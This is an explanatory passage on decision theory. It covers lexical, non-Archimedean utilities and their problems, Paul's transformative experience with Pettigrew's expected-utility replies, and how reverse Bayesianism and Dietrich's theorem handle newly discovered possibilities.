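People who cross the road may not be thinking about the risk, so their behaviour doesn't prove that they would accept it on reflection. To represent someone who would refuse the risk on reflection, we can use a *lexical* utility, which ranks consequences as a dictionary ranks words. Each consequence gets a pair of numbers, such as one for survival and one for money. We compare the first numbers, and look at the second only if the first are equal. The expected utility of an act is also a pair, made up of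 the probability-weighted average of each number. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, staying put scores (1, 0). Crossing scores just under 1 on survival, so staying put ranks higher however much money is offered for crossing.

Such utilities are called *non-Archimedean*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains that a number system is Archimedean if, for every number in it, some whole number is at least as large. An Archimedean system therefore contains nothing infinitely large or small. The real numbers are Archimedean, so multiplying a loss by a small enough probability always makes it less important than a given gain, which never happens with lexical utilities.

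The difficulty is that the second number hardly ever matters, because almost any two acts differ slightly in how likely they are to kill you. One restaurant is a few steps further away than another, or its stairs are a little steeper. A lexical agent would have to choose the safer restaurant however bad the food was, and the food would affect her choice only if the two risks were exactly equal. She may say that she cares about food, friends and money, but they would almost never affect what she did.

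Moral prohibitions raise the same problem. If it is wrong to kill an innocent person whatever else is at stake, we could put avoiding killing first in a lexical ranking. But Steele and Stefánsson point out that very many acts, such as driving to visit a friend, carry some chance of killing an innocent person. We could ignore any risk below some threshold, such as one in a million, but then what we may do would depend on whether we describe a series of trips as one act or many. A thousand trips might each be permissible because each has a risk just below the threshold, while a plan to make all thousand would be forbidden because its total risk is nearly one in a thousand. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a similar objection in 2006.

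The philosophers Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches defend lexical utilities for catastrophes as a way of making the precautionary principle exact, for example in climate policy. Steele and Stefánsson report Stefánsson's 2024 objection that the theory is too sensitive to trivial differences when the thing to avoid comes in degrees. If avoiding deaths in an epidemic takes absolute priority, for instance, a policy that leads to 999,999 deaths must rank above one that leads to a million, even if the second is far better for everyone who survives. Daniel Steel, Bartha and DesRoches replied in 2025. Steele and Stefánsson allow that a lexical rule may still be useful to decision-makers who have little information or can't do the calculations.

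A very large finite number can preserve most of what makes lexical utilities attractive. Someone for whom death is 50 million times as bad as $10 is good will refuse to risk her life for $10 at any odds she is likely to notice, but she can still choose a restaurant by its food. If she rejects every finite number, however, her preferences are hard to measure. In a standard gamble between full health and immediate death, she will refuse any risk of death to escape a mild illness. The method would then give the illness a value of 1, the same as full health, although she would much rather be well.

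### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

So far the agent has known what the consequences would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't know in advance what some of the most important ones will be like. One of her examples is having a first child. Paul thinks a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one, even if she knows a great deal about sleep, money and schools. If the value of parenthood to her depends on what it is like, she can't assign it a utility, so she can't use the weighting rule. The experience may also change what she wants. Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and *personally* transformative if it changes her deepest preferences.

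Paul allows that such a choice can be rational if a person makes it on other grounds, such as duty. A person could also choose to become a parent to find out what it is like and who she will become, whether or not she will enjoy it. But Paul thinks most people believe they should decide in some other way.

Richard Pettigrew replied in 2015 that the theory can treat the woman's ignorance of her own utilities like any other uncertainty, by including the unknown utility in the description of the state. Suppose remaining childless is worth 50 to her. From what she knows of herself and of parents, she assigns probability 0.7 to parenthood being worth 80 to her and 0.3 to its being worth 10. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59, which is more than 50, so she should have a child. She doesn't need to imagine parenthood to do this calculation. The student choosing between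 two careers could not use this method if the careers are truly incomparable, because there would be no unknown fact to assign probabilities to.

Paul responds that other people's reports may be a poor guide to how this woman would feel, and that someone who decides such a personal matter from statistics is no longer choosing from her own point of view. The first point is a reason to spread the probabilities more widely, not to abandon them. The second is about what makes a choice authentic, and a person could accept it and still agree that the calculation is rational.

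Changes in what she wants are harder to handle. Suppose childlessness is worth 60 to her now and parenthood 40, but parenthood would be worth 90 to her if she became a parent. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes averaging the utilities of a person's present and future selves. With equal weights, parenthood scores 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 65. If she would keep her present values by staying childless, childlessness scores 60, so she should have a child. But the theory doesn't fix the weights, and if her present self gets more than 0.6 of the weight, she should stay childless.

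The average also depends on putting both selves on one scale. Halving every utility of her future self would leave that self's preferences unchanged, but parenthood would then score 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 45 = 42.5. As with two different people, preferences alone don't determine how the two scales compare. She may have better evidence for comparing her own selves, since they share a memory and a temperament. But she needs some evidence of this kind before she can use Pettigrew's method.

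### Consequences that come to light later

The woman knew that parenthood was possible, but people sometimes make decisions without having thought of every possibility. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) gives the example of a planner who is deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power station and hasn't thought of tsunamis. Savage's theory takes the lists of states and consequences as fixed, so it doesn't cover what the planner should do when he does think of tsunamis.

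The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed an answer in 2013. In their theory, a state specifies which consequence each act would lead to. Two acts and two consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, five of them new. If he discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two according to what the new act would lead to.

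Their rule for probabilities is *reverse Bayesianism*. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Suppose the planner had given a quiet future a probability of 0.9 and an earthquake 0.1. He now thinks of tsunamis and gives them 0.05. The remaining 0.95 is divided in the old ratio of nine to one, so a quiet future gets 0.855 and an earthquake 0.095. The name comes from the ordinary Bayesian rule, under which someone who rules out a possibility keeps the ratios between those that remain. The rule doesn't determine how probable the new possibility is.

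Dietrich proves a version of Savage's theorem that allows for such changes, with three rules for revising an agent's numbers:

- The utilities of consequences that stay the same may change only in their zero and unit, as on any interval scale.
- The probabilities of events that stay the same keep their ratios, as in reverse Bayesianism.
- Enough probabilities never change at all. These represent objective risks.

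Suppose the planner's utilities are 0 for having no power station, 0.4 for one that often shuts down and 1 for one that runs steadily. He then realises that a tsunami could cause a meltdown. If we set the meltdown at 0 and keep steady power at 1, having no power station might move up to 0.9. Under the first rule, the unreliable station must then be at 0.94, because it has to stay 0.4 of the way from no station to steady power. Adding the meltdown shrinks the differences between the original three outcomes on the new scale but keeps their proportions.

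In Karni and Vierø's theory, only the probabilities change. We could get the same result for the planner by keeping his old numbers and giving the meltdown a utility of −9. But Dietrich shows that across many changes of awareness, we generally can't scale the utilities so that all the old ones stay fixed.

Dietrich also covers cases in which someone divides a consequence more finely. A person choosing what to cook may forget to consider how salty the dish will taste. Once she thinks of it, "the dish, too salty" and "the dish, well seasoned" replace "the dish" on her list of consequences, so the first rule places no limit on their utilities. Jeffrey's equation would make the old utility an average of the new ones if she had probabilities for how salty the dish would be, but she had none because she had never considered the question.

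Reverse Bayesianism has critics, including Steele and Stefánsson and Anna Mahtani, because a new possibility may bear on the old ones. When the planner thinks of tsunamis, he may remember that earthquakes under the sea cause them, and realise that the island must lie near a fault. An earthquake then becomes more probable compared with a quiet future, so the ratio should change. Karni and Vierø could answer that he has both become aware of a possibility and noticed some evidence, and that their rule covers only the first. But people often do both at once, and it may be impossible to tell how much of the change is due to each.

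Both theories describe what to do after a discovery. Before one, a person may suspect that she has overlooked something without knowing what. Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest that she can judge how likely and how serious this is from how often she has been surprised in the past. Steele and Stefánsson think her position may differ only in degree from ordinary uncertainty, since people only partly understand most of the consequences they do consider.

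For the woman with the job offer abroad, moving was worth 56 and staying at home 53. Suppose she has learned from earlier moves to expect surprises, and that a move with a surprise is worth 30 on average. If she gives "something I haven't thought of" a probability of 0.1, moving is worth 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × 30 = 53.4, and she should still go. If she gives it a probability above about 0.12 and expects no surprises at home, she should stay.
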